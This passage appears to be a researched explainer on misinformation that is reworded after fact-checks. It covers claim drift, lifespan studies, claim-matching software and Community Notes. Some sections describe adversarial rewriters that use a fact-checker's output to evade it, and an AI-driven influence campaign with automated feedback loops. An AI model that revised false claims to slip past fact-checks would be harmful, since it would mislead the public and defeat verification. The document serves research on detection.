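# Adaptive misinformation: false claims that are revised in response to fact-checks

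## What is an adaptive misinformation system, and what can it learn from a fact-check?

An adaptive misinformation system is a person, a team or a computer program that publishes a false claim, watches how fact-checkers and platforms respond, changes the claim so that the response no longer applies to it, and publishes the new version. It can repeat this cycle any number of times. A system counts as adaptive only if its later posts depend on what happened to earlier ones, so someone who posts the same rumour fifty times does not qualify.

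In this field, a claim is a single statement that somebody could check, such as "the council voted to close the library". A narrative is the broader story that many separate claims support, such as the story that the council is running down public services. A variant is a changed version of a claim, whoever or whatever changed it. Fact-checkers usually judge one claim at a time, and a narrative can survive the debunking of any one claim, so a spreader who cares mainly about the narrative has a reason to keep changing the claims.

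Scholars disagree about what "misinformation" covers. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers, lists two usages. Some writers use the word for any false or misleading information. Others use it only for falsehoods that people spread without meaning harm, and call falsehoods spread knowingly to cause harm "disinformation". *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broad sense, regardless of intent. The broad sense is more practical for claims that change, because an outsider can seldom tell whether someone reworded a claim on purpose.

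A large language model is a computer program, trained on huge amounts of text, that can write or reword a passage on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Spreaders of misinformation can use them to produce and reword false claims, and fact-checkers use them to look for evidence. Wei and colleagues add that the model inside a fact-checking tool can be the weak point that an attacker targets.

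### Where fact-checks come from and how they reach people

A fact-check is a published judgement on whether a claim is true, together with the evidence for that judgement. It consists of a verdict, which is a rating such as "true", "false" or "partly false", and the stated reasons for that rating. The reasons are public by design. The International Fact-Checking Network, a body at the Poynter Institute whose members sign a common code, requires them to document and source each fact-check so that others can replicate it. In the network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, 96.4% reported no paywall on any fact-check, and 62.8% reported that they do not block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. This openness allows anyone to retrace the work, including whoever made the false claim.

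Software can do part of the work of fact-checking. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated fact-checker as a four-stage pipeline that picks out claims worth checking, searches for evidence, predicts a verdict and, in some systems, writes a justification. The usual verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". A claim passes the first stage only if it is specific enough to check and could do harm if false.

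Readers find fact-checks in four main ways. The oldest is an article on the fact-checker's own site, now often with a short video. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries for the Duke Reporters' Lab, which tracks the field. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. An article on its own doesn't remove the false post, and many people who saw the post will never see the article.

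Platform labels close that gap by attaching the fact-check to the post. They are a form of content moderation, in which a platform labels, demotes or removes posts under its rules. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, still runs a labelling programme with outside fact-checkers in much of the world, though it ended the programme in the United States. Labels spread to matching posts through claim matching, which finds the existing fact-check that covers a newly seen post. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, explains that automated systems can label copies of a debunked claim as soon as they find them. Meta reported 49.34 million labelled items in the EU for 2025. Under the American programme, a "false" rating also reduced a post's reach.

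In the United States, Meta now relies on crowd-written notes, a format that X, formerly Twitter, developed under the name Community Notes. Users write a note on a post, other users rate it, and the note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Mündges compares Meta's figure of 50,000 notes published over a year and a half with the EU's 49.34 million labels. The two numbers count different things, since one fact-check can label thousands of copies while each note covers a single post, but much of his point is that every copy needs a new note and a new round of voting. Notes on Meta's platforms also don't reduce a post's reach. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Meta is now testing the system in sixteen Latin American countries, and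 *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's own oversight board wants professional fact-checking kept alongside it. X's notes also come less from a crowd of users than they did. Mündges cites reporting that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026.

Chatbot answers are the newest route and by far the fastest. On X, users can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it is true. Wack and Warren, in *Fact-check?* (2026), collected such questions from January and February 2026 and found a median wait for an answer of 59 seconds. Of the 29,294 posts that users had questioned, 3.3% displayed a Community Note when the researchers checked months later, and the median note had appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. However,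 Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, in *Asking Grok* (2026), found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences.

### The library that nobody sold

Suppose a post about an invented town reads, "On 3 March the council voted to sell the library." A fact-checker reads the minutes of the 3 March meeting, finds no such vote, and publishes a verdict of "false", citing the minutes. The fact-check completely refutes this first version of the claim.

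Version 2 drops the date and says, "The council is planning to sell the library." The old fact-check still refutes the claim that the council voted, but version 2 no longer mentions a vote, and minutes without one are compatible with a plan that has not yet reached a meeting. To check version 2, a fact-checker has to start again with budget drafts, committee papers and a call to the council's press office, and may end up with "we found no evidence of a plan", which is weaker than "there was no vote". An automated checker with only the old minutes should return "not enough information".

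Version 3 is a question: "Why won't the council rule out selling the library?" The old fact-check doesn't refute anything in it. The question still makes a checkable suggestion, that someone asked the council and it declined to answer, but if the council has simply never commented, version 3 is close to literally true. It might not even enter the pipeline under the test that Liu and colleagues describe, since it contains no specific statement to look up. The council is best placed to respond, because it can announce that it has no intention of selling. The narrative is the same in all three versions, that the council wants to get rid of the library.

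Version 1 described an event that readers could be angry about, but after this retreat, version 3 offers only a suspicion. It would take experiments to find out whether the suspicion has the same effect on people.

A variant may have to get past a claim matcher, a checker and a reader, and getting past one does not mean it will get past the others. Version 2 shares most of its words with version 1, so a matcher may well link it to the old fact-check. The platform would then label a post about a plan with a fact-check about a vote, and the author could fairly complain that the label does not answer the post. Version 3 gets past the checker because it contains little that can be checked. A reader who remembers from the original fact-check that the last story about the library was false may discount the next one, even though the first being false does not logically imply that the next one is.

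### What the response gives away

The move from version 1 to version 2 needed information, and responses differ a lot in how much they supply. From poorest to richest, the signals are roughly these:

1. Removal, or silence. If the post disappears, its author learns that something about the post or the account broke a rule, and nothing about what. If nothing happens, the author cannot tell a post that nobody examined from one that a checker examined and let pass.
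2. A label, such as "missing context". The author now knows that the platform has noticed this post and roughly what kind of fault it found.
3. A verdict. "False", on version 1, still leaves several candidates: the date, the vote, the sale, the building.
4. Stated reasons. "The minutes of 3 March record no vote on the library" picks out the vote and the date and leaves the idea of a sale alone. Version 2 follows from that sentence almost mechanically.
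5. A rise or fall in reach, meaning how many people see the post. Reach comes with no explanation, so its place at the end of the list is debatable. But it measures what the spreader actually wants, it exists for posts that nobody has checked, and it allows a comparison between two versions.

These signals are noisier in practice than they appear in the list. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, points out that removal is hard to hide, because all views and replies stop at once and the author can ask a friend to look for the post. Quiet demotion is harder to detect, because visibility on a platform changes constantly and a drop may come from a bored audience, stronger competition or a change to the ranking formula. Verdicts are inconsistent too. Wack and Warren cite a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok's verdict matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while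 the professionals matched one another 59.3% of the time.

Fact-checks vary most in the reasons they give. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link; 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave only a verdict. Community Notes give much more detail. Contributors explain their judgement and link to sources, and X publishes every note, including those that never appear under a post, with its ratings and status history. The release of 1 October 2026 contained 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings.

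Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act also gives posters information directly. A platform that removes or demotes a post as illegal or against its terms must send the poster a "clear and specific statement of reasons" that includes the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. The law exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which Leerssen reads as covering advertising spam but not political campaigns. Posters may learn very little from many statements of reasons. The European Commission's public database showed about 3.8 billion of them for a recent six-month period, with 43% of the decisions fully automated, and the violation that platforms reported most often was the catch-all "other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

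Platforms can argue for disclosing less about their moderation, because a rule-breaker who gets a notice can open a new account or work out by trial and error what the filters catch. Leerssen accepts that this risk exists but suspects platforms of exaggerating it, since secrecy also spares them public criticism. Secrecy also prevents honest users from appealing demotions they never learn about. Fact-checkers have little choice but to give their reasons, because a verdict without them gives readers no grounds to believe it.

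### Drift, human revision and automated revision

Claims also drift, meaning they change without anyone planning it. Someone retells the library story, forgets the date, and "voted to sell" becomes "is selling". Drift can produce version 2 word for word. Researchers can study it by comparing large numbers of posts, but this shows only that the wording changed. Models of how falsehoods spread often leave drift out. For example, *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (2026) treats its false claim as relatively stable, though it acknowledges that damaging narratives online often mutate, and leaves the failure of corrections across variants to future work.

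Revision is deliberate change to a claim in response to a fact-check, label or removal. When human operators revise a claim, perhaps as part of an influence operation (an organised, usually covert, effort to shift what a public believes or discusses), the evidence has to come from individual cases. An investigator must show that the operators saw the response and changed the claim because of it. Posts alone are rarely enough to show this, so the investigator needs internal documents or very suggestive timing.

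Software can in principle run all four steps without a person, and several research groups have built experimental rewriters that use a fact-checker's output as feedback. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a false text gets past the system under test. This rate shows what is possible against that system, but it is no evidence that anyone is doing this to the public. Xiong and colleagues describe attackers who "iteratively mutate" deceptive content and probe moderation systems, but this description is a threat model, the set of assumptions about an adversary that a security study starts from.

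*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, makes the boldest claim about automated loops. It contrasts the operations of 2016–2020, in which people adjusted their tactics by hand after seeing results, with AI-enabled ones that run on "automated feedback loops". It describes a seven-day health campaign by such a system and credits it with reaching more than 85,000 users. The paper does not make clear whether the campaign ran on live platforms or in a simulation, so it is weak evidence of how such systems behave on real platforms. The system shifted towards emotional content after this outperformed analytical content three to one, and it posted replies to fact-checks as they emerged. Both are adaptation, but the paper does not describe the system rewriting a refuted claim around the reasons a fact-checker gave, as happens in version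 2 of the library story.

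## How do false claims change as they spread, and do the changed ones last longer?

Because claims drift, an investigator who suspects deliberate revision first needs to know how much change to expect without it.

The broadest evidence comes from *Lost in translation* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which compared 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages and used software to link those about the same claim. Fact-checkers had examined about 10% of the claims (more than 27,000) more than once, and about a third of these appeared in more than one language. Versions of a claim grew less alike over time, and they changed more when the claim moved into another language. Fact-checkers also took longer over claims that had moved between languages.

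However, the texts in this comparison are fact-checks, which describe the false claim in a journalist's words. Two journalists may summarise the same post differently, and translation adds more differences, so some of the measured change probably comes from the summaries and translations. The study is good evidence that similar claims keep coming back, but weaker evidence of how much the posts changed.

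### Measuring how long a claim lasts

In *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026) started with 2.77 billion posts about COVID-19 on X from January 2020 to November 2022. They searched these with 37 keyword patterns drawn from 562 fact-checking articles, then used a language model to remove posts that did not concern a conspiracy theory. That left 446,829 posts, all in English. The study is not fully independent of *Lost in translation*, which all three also worked on and which groups texts in much the same way.

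The researchers then sorted the posts into claims. A sentence-embedding model turns each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each pair of posts gets a similarity score, which is 1 when their lists match. The researchers linked any two posts that scored above 0.88 and treated each connected group as one claim. Suppose "the council voted to sell the library" scores 0.90 against "the council is selling the library", which scores 0.90 against "the council is selling off the old library". All three belong to one claim, even if the first and third score only 0.85 against each other. This chaining lets change build up within a claim. The similarity between indirectly linked posts fell as the time between them grew, mostly within the first thirty days.

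Cheng and colleagues counted a claim as finished once thirty days had passed without a post, and measured its lifespan from its first post to its last. They studied these lifespans with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. Its basic quantity is the survival function S(t), the share of claims still going after t days. The simplest way to estimate S(t) is to multiply the shares of remaining claims that survive each day. If 20 of 100 claims end on day 2, and 8 of the remaining 80 end on day 3, then S is 0.80 after day 2 and 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 after day 3.

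To compare groups while holding other things constant, the researchers assumed that survival follows a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^ρ), where λ sets the time scale and ρ determines whether a claim's risk of ending rises or falls with age. They estimated ρ at about 0.7, and any value below 1 means that the risk is highest when a claim is new. In this model, a feature of a claim, such as early rewording, multiplies λ by a factor called the time ratio. A time ratio of 2 means that claims with the feature take twice as long to reach every stage, so if half of the claims without it have ended by day 10, half of the claims with it have ended by day 20.

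### A time ratio of 1.27

For their main test, Cheng and colleagues measured how much each claim changed in its first 24 hours only, by averaging the distance between its early posts and its first post. They call this "drift", but it includes both planned and unplanned changes. They then compared claims with no early change, below-median change and above-median change, controlling for the numbers of early posts, users, likes and retweets, and for how many followers the users had.

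Claims with above-median change lasted 27% longer than claims with none (time ratio 1.27, p < 0.005). Claims with smaller changes lasted about as long as unchanged ones (0.99, p = 0.84). Shortening the window from a day to an hour gave almost the same time ratios, 1.28 and 0.95 respectively.

The paper's introduction describes this as a "27% higher likelihood to persist", but a time ratio measures how much longer claims last. How much it raises the chance of lasting to a given day depends on the day. With ρ at 0.7, if half of the unchanged claims are still going on some day, about 56% of the changed ones are. If a fifth of the unchanged claims are still going, about 26% of the changed ones are. The gain is roughly six percentage points in both cases.

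Claims in the above-median group may also have changed very little. The median distance was only 0.006, on a scale where identical posts score 0, so swapping a few words could put a claim in that group. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a claim doesn't need a massive rewrite to last longer, which fits these distances, although the very smallest changes had no effect. Early change predicts lifespan only weakly. The one-hour version of the model correctly identifies which of two claims lasted longer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

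The result also covers a minority of claims, because the researchers left out the roughly 79% that did not survive their first day. It is therefore unknown whether rewording helps a claim get through that day, when the risk of ending is highest.

### Who did what to whom

In a second set of tests, the researchers used a language model to extract an actor, an action and a target from each post, then sorted these into groups such as "media organisation" or "political party". For example, the actor changed in a claim about child trafficking because one post accused the national media and another accused the Democratic Party. Of the claims that lasted more than a day, 581 changed in at least one of the three parts and 1,793 did not. A fifth of the changed claims lasted more than 25 days, while a fifth of the unchanged ones lasted more than 10 days.

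| What changed | Time ratio, tested alone | Time ratio, tested with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 2.92 | 1.46 |
| Action | 2.89 | 1.68 |
| Target | 2.86 | 1.39 |

The numbers in the middle column are weaker evidence than the 1.27, though they look far more impressive. The three kinds of change tend to occur together (their correlation is about 0.80), so the model cannot cleanly separate them, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the sizes are unstable. The bigger problem is that these tests counted changes over a claim's whole life. A claim that lasts three months usually collects more posts than one that lasts three days, and every extra post is another chance for a new actor or target to appear. The changes could therefore be a result of long life rather than its cause, as the hypothesis proposes. The 24-hour test largely avoids this problem because it measures the change first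 and the later lifespan afterwards.

The same doubt applies to a third set of tests, on types of vocabulary. Claims lasted more than twice as long (time ratio 2.22) when their use of social words, such as those for family and friends, shifted between posts, but only 38 claims showed such a shift. The ratio for words about thinking and reasoning was 1.67.

### Simplification, assimilation and the moving laboratory

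To see how the claims changed, Cheng and colleagues read pairs of posts from long-lasting claims. They coded each pair using categories from Allport and Postman's 1946 analysis of rumour, and two patterns stood out.

One change was simplification. Labels such as "hoax", or calls to wake up or vote, replace explanations, and words about reasoning disappear. Simplification can also unintentionally make a claim harder to check, as when the library story loses its date.

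The other was assimilation, in which people bend a message towards what they already think. In one pair, one post reported on "people who proclaim" a theory, while the other called the matter the "biggest hoax in history" and added a plot to depopulate the world. In other pairs, the supposed victims were young people in one post and children in the other. The researchers caution that such pairs show two moments and do not establish the direction of change, so they cannot show that claims generally get more extreme as they age.

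The lab-leak stories about COVID-19 show a larger kind of change. People first blamed the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, an accusation still in dispute, then a laboratory in Winnipeg, Canada, and then Fort Detrick, a US military site. Cheng and colleagues suggest that swapping the laboratory kept the theories going. The central claim, that a laboratory released the virus, stayed the same, but each new accusation needed its own fact-check because evidence that clears Winnipeg has no bearing on Fort Detrick. The example doesn't show why the laboratory changed, and people in different countries may simply have preferred different culprits.

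In a 2018 study of political rumours on social media, Shin and colleagues found that misinformation recurs over time, often with new details that fit the moment. The thirty-day rule works badly for such rumours, because it would count one as finished if it went quiet for two months between political events.

### Do changed claims also spread further?

How long a claim lasts and how much it spreads are separate outcomes. In the one-hour version of the lifespan model, claims with more early retweets ended slightly sooner. Yan, Lin and Chung (2022), in *Are Mutated Misinformation More Contagious?*, studied spread directly, using about 240,000 tweets from January to May 2020 that linked to news articles. In 63% of the tweets, users added nothing to the link or headline. In 15% they added a comment to the headline, and in 22% they wrote mostly in their own words.

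The main reported result is that changed information spread "1.28 times more". This figure is based on whether a tweet received at least one like or retweet, which about half did. It matches the odds ratio implied by the paper's regression coefficient (e^0.243 ≈ 1.28), and its similarity to the time ratio of 1.27 is a coincidence. The safest reading is that tweets with more original text had better odds of getting at least one like or retweet. The study does not show that they got 28% more retweets.

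"Mutation" also has a different meaning here, because the article stays the same while users add commentary, which may reject it. One tweet in the sample shared a story with the words "Not true" and reported that its author had just bought eight masks. Users added commentary least often to stories from the least credible outlets, where 76% of tweets were plain copies, compared with 60% for the most credible outlets. Yan and colleagues report that commentary helped less credible stories more, but this rests on a causal model used to infer the likely direction of an effect. In their ordinary regression, the effect was smallest for the least credible outlets.

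Puri, Hassler and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, provide a rough check in *Digital cloning of online social networks* (2024). In their data from X, posts that reshared something with added commentary got about 50% more views on average than plain reshares. But users chose whether to add commentary, and those who did may already have had more attentive followers.

### Rewording on purpose

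Some people do change their wording deliberately to evade moderation software, by respelling a word they expect it to catch or replacing the word with a substitute that other members of their community understand. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes this slang, known as "algospeak", and cites an earlier case that Chancellor and colleagues documented in 2016 in online communities that promote eating disorders. During the pandemic, people also disguised words in posts about vaccines. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) reproduces several disguised spellings of *vacuna*, the Spanish word for vaccine, and credits them to EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that researches disinformation.

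Coded spelling differs from the change in the library story. A respelled post makes the same claim, so the old fact-check still refutes it, and the new spelling affects only whether software detects the post. Many users probably adopt a code because they have heard that a word gets posts removed, without having lost a post themselves. They are responding to moderation indirectly, and this can happen without a fact-check.

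*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tests seven language models on 700 examples built from English-language COVID-19 misinformation, covering seven categories of coded wording and five levels of disguise. As the disguise got heavier, the models detected less of the misinformation but also understood less of the coded wording, a relationship that S-shaped curves partly describe. This suggests that a spreader can't hide a message completely and still expect strangers to follow it.

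No people took part in the experiment, so "understood" here means understood by the models. Community members who use a code every day may read it far more easily than a model does, and newcomers may do worse than the model. The trade-off probably holds in some form for human readers, but the study does not show where the balance lies for them.

Cheng and colleagues found the posts for their lifespan study by keyword, so they would have missed any coded spellings that their search patterns did not cover. Their data probably contain less deliberate rewording than there was on X.

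### Did fact-checks cause any of the change?

These studies don't show that people changed the claims in response to fact-checks. Cheng and colleagues observed what people posted and did not measure whether anyone had seen a fact-check. They suggest that changed claims last longer because new wording feels fresh and wins back people who had lost interest, or revives a claim that people had half forgotten. This is plausible, but they did not test it against other explanations.

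Claims that change early may last longer because of their subject. A claim about vaccines during a vaccination campaign attracts many people, who phrase it in many ways, and the news keeps it going for months. The model controls for the size of the early audience but not for topic. The difference may also come from the comparison group. Claims with no early change include those repeated word for word, as copy-and-paste campaigns and automated accounts do, and these may fade for reasons unrelated to wording. Changed claims may also last because corrections no longer fit them, which is the explanation that matters most for adaptive misinformation. Without data on who saw a correction, nobody can separate this explanation from the others.

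The grouping method makes this last explanation especially hard to test. It is meant to group posts as one claim only if a single fact-check could answer them all, so the changes it records are mostly ones that leave the old fact-check valid. If an effective revision scored below 0.88 against every earlier post, the method would record the old claim as ending and a new one as starting. For the same reason, the measurements could easily miss a switch from one accused laboratory to another, and the study acknowledges that it does not follow claims that turn into substantively different ones.

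Even the meaning of a claim's lifespan is a little uncertain. The filter checked whether a post contained or reflected statements related to a conspiracy theory, so a post mocking the theory could also pass. The researchers also attached the text of a quoted or replied-to post to the reply before comparing posts. A reply that corrected a claim could be grouped with it and add to the claim's measured change and lifespan. If that happened often, some of the 27% would come from people arguing about a claim rather than repeating it.

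*Misinformation more likely to use non-specific authority references*, an analysis of two COVID-19 myths on Twitter, found that debunking tweets took seven days to match the misinformation in number. If that delay was typical, few people who reworded a claim in its first 24 hours could have been responding to a correction, and ordinary retelling more likely caused the early changes. This is indirect evidence from only two myths, and a few early corrections could still have reached the most active spreaders. The delay may also no longer hold, now that users on X can get an answer from Grok in about a minute.

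A direct test would compare a claim's wording before and after a fact-check, but no published study appears to do this for a large set of claims. Such a study would need the time the fact-check became visible, some record of which spreaders saw it, and a set of similar claims that were not fact-checked. Wording changes fastest in a claim's first month and more slowly after that, so without the comparison set, a fact-check published in week three would seem to have caused a slowdown that was due to the claim's age. Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims that are already spreading widely, so the two sets would need to match on reach as well as age.

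### Simulated claims

Puri and colleagues tried to get around the missing data by using a language model to simulate users. They built a copy of a real network of about 10,000 X users and had the model predict what users would add when they reshared a post. The predictions had an average similarity of 0.54 to what the users actually wrote, a moderate match. Only about 1% of the users had posted enough commentary for the model to imitate them, and including their changes altered the simulated spread by less than 1%. Because so few users could change anything, this result is almost no evidence about whether changes affect how claims spread.

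*MPCG* (Chong, Tang and Tung, 2025) simulated how claims change by having a model rewrite claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact in the role of a Democrat, a Republican or a moderate. The model did this for three rounds, seeing the earlier versions in the second and third. The claims moved further from the originals with each round but stayed on topic. Common misinformation classifiers scored up to 49.7% lower on the generated claims. But a language model chose the verdicts that counted as correct, using the evidence PolitiFact had gathered for the original claims, so some of the drop may come from verdicts or evidence that did not fit the new wording.

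The simulation cannot show how fast real claims change or in which direction, because its instructions required a new claim in every round. It also has no audience that repeats some versions and ignores the rest. The generated claims took more effort to read than the originals, which seems to be the opposite of what happens in real posts, since simplification was one of the two main patterns that Cheng and colleagues saw on X.

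## Does an existing fact-check still reach a claim that has been reworded?

If only the wording has changed, software can usually match a claim to the existing fact-check, though it misses more matches when words are misspelled or names are replaced. It is less reliable at judging whether the fact-check addresses the post, which matters most when someone has changed what the claim asserts.

### How software finds the old fact-check

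A typical claim matcher works in four steps:

1. A sentence-embedding model, as in the study by Cheng and colleagues, turns every stored fact-check and each new post into a vector (a list of numbers).
2. The software compares the post's vector with the stored ones and retrieves the nearest, perhaps fifty.
3. A slower model, the reranker, scores the post against each of the fifty and puts them in a better order.
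4. The system attaches the top fact-check if its score is high enough, or passes the post to a person.

The second step takes little computation because the software calculates the stored vectors only once. The reranker has to run again for every pair of post and fact-check, so the software applies it only to a shortlist. BM25, an older search method, uses no vectors and ranks fact-checks by the words they share with the post, giving more weight to rare words.

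Researchers often score the ranking with mean average precision, or MAP. A post with one correct fact-check scores 1 if that fact-check ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if it is missing from the list. If three posts score 1, 1/2 and 0, the MAP is their mean, 0.5. If a post has two correct fact-checks, ranked first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, and the post scores their average, 0.75. MAP@20 counts only the top twenty places.

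Tests of this kind normally use posts that have a correct fact-check somewhere in the collection. They don't penalise a matcher for returning a fact-check when none applies, which is the case for most posts on a real platform.

### What each kind of edit costs

The most detailed test of reworded claims is *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025). Its two main datasets are CheckThat22, which pairs 2,592 claims from tweets with 14,231 fact-checks stored as short statements, and FactCheckTweet, which has 3,578 claims and 59,951 fact-checks stored as full articles. The researchers edited only the claims in the test portions (202 and 537, respectively) and compared BM25 with eleven embedding models.

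GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, made most of the edits. It added typos and slang, negated the claim, replaced names, rewrote the whole text, or put it into a dialect such as Nigerian Pidgin or Jamaican Patois. A simple program changed the capitalization. GPT-4o then checked its own edits and discarded any reworded claims that the original fact-check no longer applied to.

The figures below are the median change in MAP@20 across the twelve methods, in points on a scale of 0 to 100. Where an edit had a lighter and a heavier version, the figure is for the heavier one.

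| Edit | Short statements, search only | Short statements, with reranker | Full articles, search only | Full articles, with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and slang | −6 | −2 | −8 | −7 |
| Every name replaced | −5 | −1 | −11 | −12 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −5 | −1 | −8 | −1 |
| Double negation | −4 | −7 | −1 | +4 |
| Rewrite by a language model | +1 | −1 | −3 | +2 |

Replacing names caused the most lasting loss. With full articles, the reranker recovered none of the typical loss, though this result comes from only 164 claims because GPT-4o's check discarded the rest.

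Results differed widely between models, which the medians don't show. One model lost 35 points on the short statements when claims were put in capitals, because it treats "apple" and "Apple" as different words, while four other methods lost nothing. Another model lost 27 points from a single negation. The largest models generally lost much less. NV-Embed-v2, which has about seven billion parameters, lost less than three points on every edit with the short statements, but 13 when every name changed and the fact-checks were full articles.

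A good MAP on negated claims can also be misleading. Someone who writes "it is not true that the council voted to sell the library" is correcting the claim. A matcher should return the old fact-check to a researcher who searches with this sentence, but a platform that used the match to label the post "false" would be mislabelling a correction.

### Why a full rewrite can be easier to match than a typo

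Rewrites by a language model did almost no harm to the methods' scores on the short statements, even though a model can change nearly every word of a claim. Seven of the twelve methods scored higher on the heavily rewritten claims than on the originals, and none lost more than two points.

On the full articles, however, ten of the twelve methods scored lower in the search step when claims were heavily rewritten. The small, widely used model all-mpnet-base-v2 lost 9 points, compared with 11 for typos and 4 for replaced names. The reranker then recovered nearly all of the loss, leaving no method more than two points down. The finding that rewrites are harmless therefore holds for the whole pipeline on both datasets, but not for search alone.

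Magomere and colleagues suggest that rewriting a claim with a language model helps by adding words to match, as query expansion does for a search engine. Language models also tend to write standard prose, as fact-checkers do. Typos make matching harder because they break words into fragments that an embedding model has rarely seen. Replacing names removes what are often the most distinctive words shared with the fact-check.

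The experiment may have made the rewrites easier to match. GPT-4o could see the fact-check while it rewrote the claim, so it could have borrowed the fact-checker's vocabulary. Three of the researchers judged a sample of 60 edits and found that GPT-4o's later check had rejected nearly half of the valid ones, so the edits that passed may have been the milder ones. No one instructed GPT-4o to avoid a match. The result shows how well matchers handle ordinary rewording, but not how well they would handle a rewriter that learns from a checker's responses.

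### Repairing the matcher

Magomere and colleagues tried three remedies on the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2. Fine-tuning trains the model further on pairs of claims and fact-checks. Distillation trains it to give an edited claim the same vector as the original, using about 71,000 pairs that a language model can produce cheaply. Claim normalisation leaves the model unchanged and has GPT-4o rewrite each post in a standard form before the search. This is much the same kind of rewriting that proved harmless earlier, but here the fact-checker does it.

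The researchers report gains of up to 17 percentage points on test claims from the same collection as the training claims, but their detailed results include larger ones. With all three remedies, MAP@20 rose from 0.66 to 0.89 on claims with replaced names and from 0.65 to 0.87 on claims in Pidgin. These scores measure only the search step.

The new data were 721 claims supplied by Meedan, a non-profit that helps fact-checkers run tiplines on WhatsApp. The unimproved model's MAP@20 was 0.53 on these claims, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 on unedited claims from the familiar collection. The change of period, platform and topics therefore lowered its score by more than 20 points, well above the typical drop from any single edit, even though the new collection held far fewer fact-checks that the model could wrongly retrieve. The best combination of improvements raised the score to 0.62.

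### A reworded claim and a new claim

A claim is reworded if the old fact-check still applies to it, and new if checking it requires different evidence, even when it supports the same narrative. In the library story, "councillors approved the library sale on 3 March" is a reworded claim because the minutes of that meeting still refute it, while "the council is planning to sell the library" is a new claim.

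The amount of rewording is a poor guide to whether an old fact-check still applies. Changing "3 March" to "10 March" alters one number, and an embedding model would probably place the two sentences very close together, but a fact-check based on the minutes of 3 March can't show what happened a week later. The fact-check's reasons also matter. Magomere and colleagues count a claim about "a Harvard study" as the same claim when it is changed to "an Oxford study". If the fact-check shows that the supposed finding is wrong, it answers both versions, but if it shows only that Harvard published no such study, the Oxford version is a new claim.

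Matching instructions are meant to capture this distinction. In *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025), a language model wrote its own guidelines for comparing two statements. These guidelines treat the same information in different words as a match, and different events, people or outcomes as a mismatch. By that standard, a planned sale does not match a vote. *Claim2Vec* (2026), which groups equivalent claims across 86 languages, assumes one factual statement per claim but acknowledges that real claims may contain several. If a post repeats the story about the vote and adds one about a secret plan, the old fact-check addresses only the story about the vote.

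Software can sometimes recognise the narrative behind a new claim. In *From Repetition to Recognition*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) used software to propose narratives from collections of disinformation. With one family of methods, 30–62% of the proposed narratives were based on a single claim, and the study's two annotators recognised many of these as disinformation narratives. A tool like this could send a new claim to a fact-checker sooner, but it can't determine whether the claim is true, since a misleading narrative may include true claims.

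### Finding the fact-check is easier than judging whether it applies

Real posts test this judgement better than edited ones. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, asked whether notes written on X could answer posts on Bluesky, a smaller social network. They searched 12.8 million Bluesky posts for 340 English text claims that had received helpful notes on X. They found at least one match for 140 of the claims (41%).

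Their pipeline first filters out posts that resemble no existing note, then picks the three nearest notes, then asks a language model whether each note would help keep a reader of the new post from being misled. The researchers traced 906 Bluesky posts that they knew had an applicable note. After filtering and ranking, 897 (99%) still had the right note on their shortlist, but the language model accepted a right note for only 635, or 70% of the original 906. The 99% is inflated because the researchers had found the 906 posts with similar search tools, but most of the known losses still came from the language model's judgement.

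The pipeline also matched notes to posts they did not fit. In a sample of 186 matches from a fresh set of posts, 135 (72.6%) were correct. The researchers had already picked the most cautious of three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test with equal numbers of good and bad matches, 96% of the matches it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 65% of the good ones. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, accepted 89% of the good ones, but only 76% of the matches it accepted were correct. Smaller models more often mistook a shared topic for an applicable note, an error that would attach the fact-check about a vote to a post about a plan.

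Two human annotators also found these cases hard, agreeing on only 74% of the sampled matches before discussing them, although some of their disagreements were simple reading errors. Notes on X may also be harder to reuse than professional fact-checks because they are limited to 280 characters and often make sense only beside the original post, while a fact-check article normally restates the claim it examines.

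### Other languages and pictures

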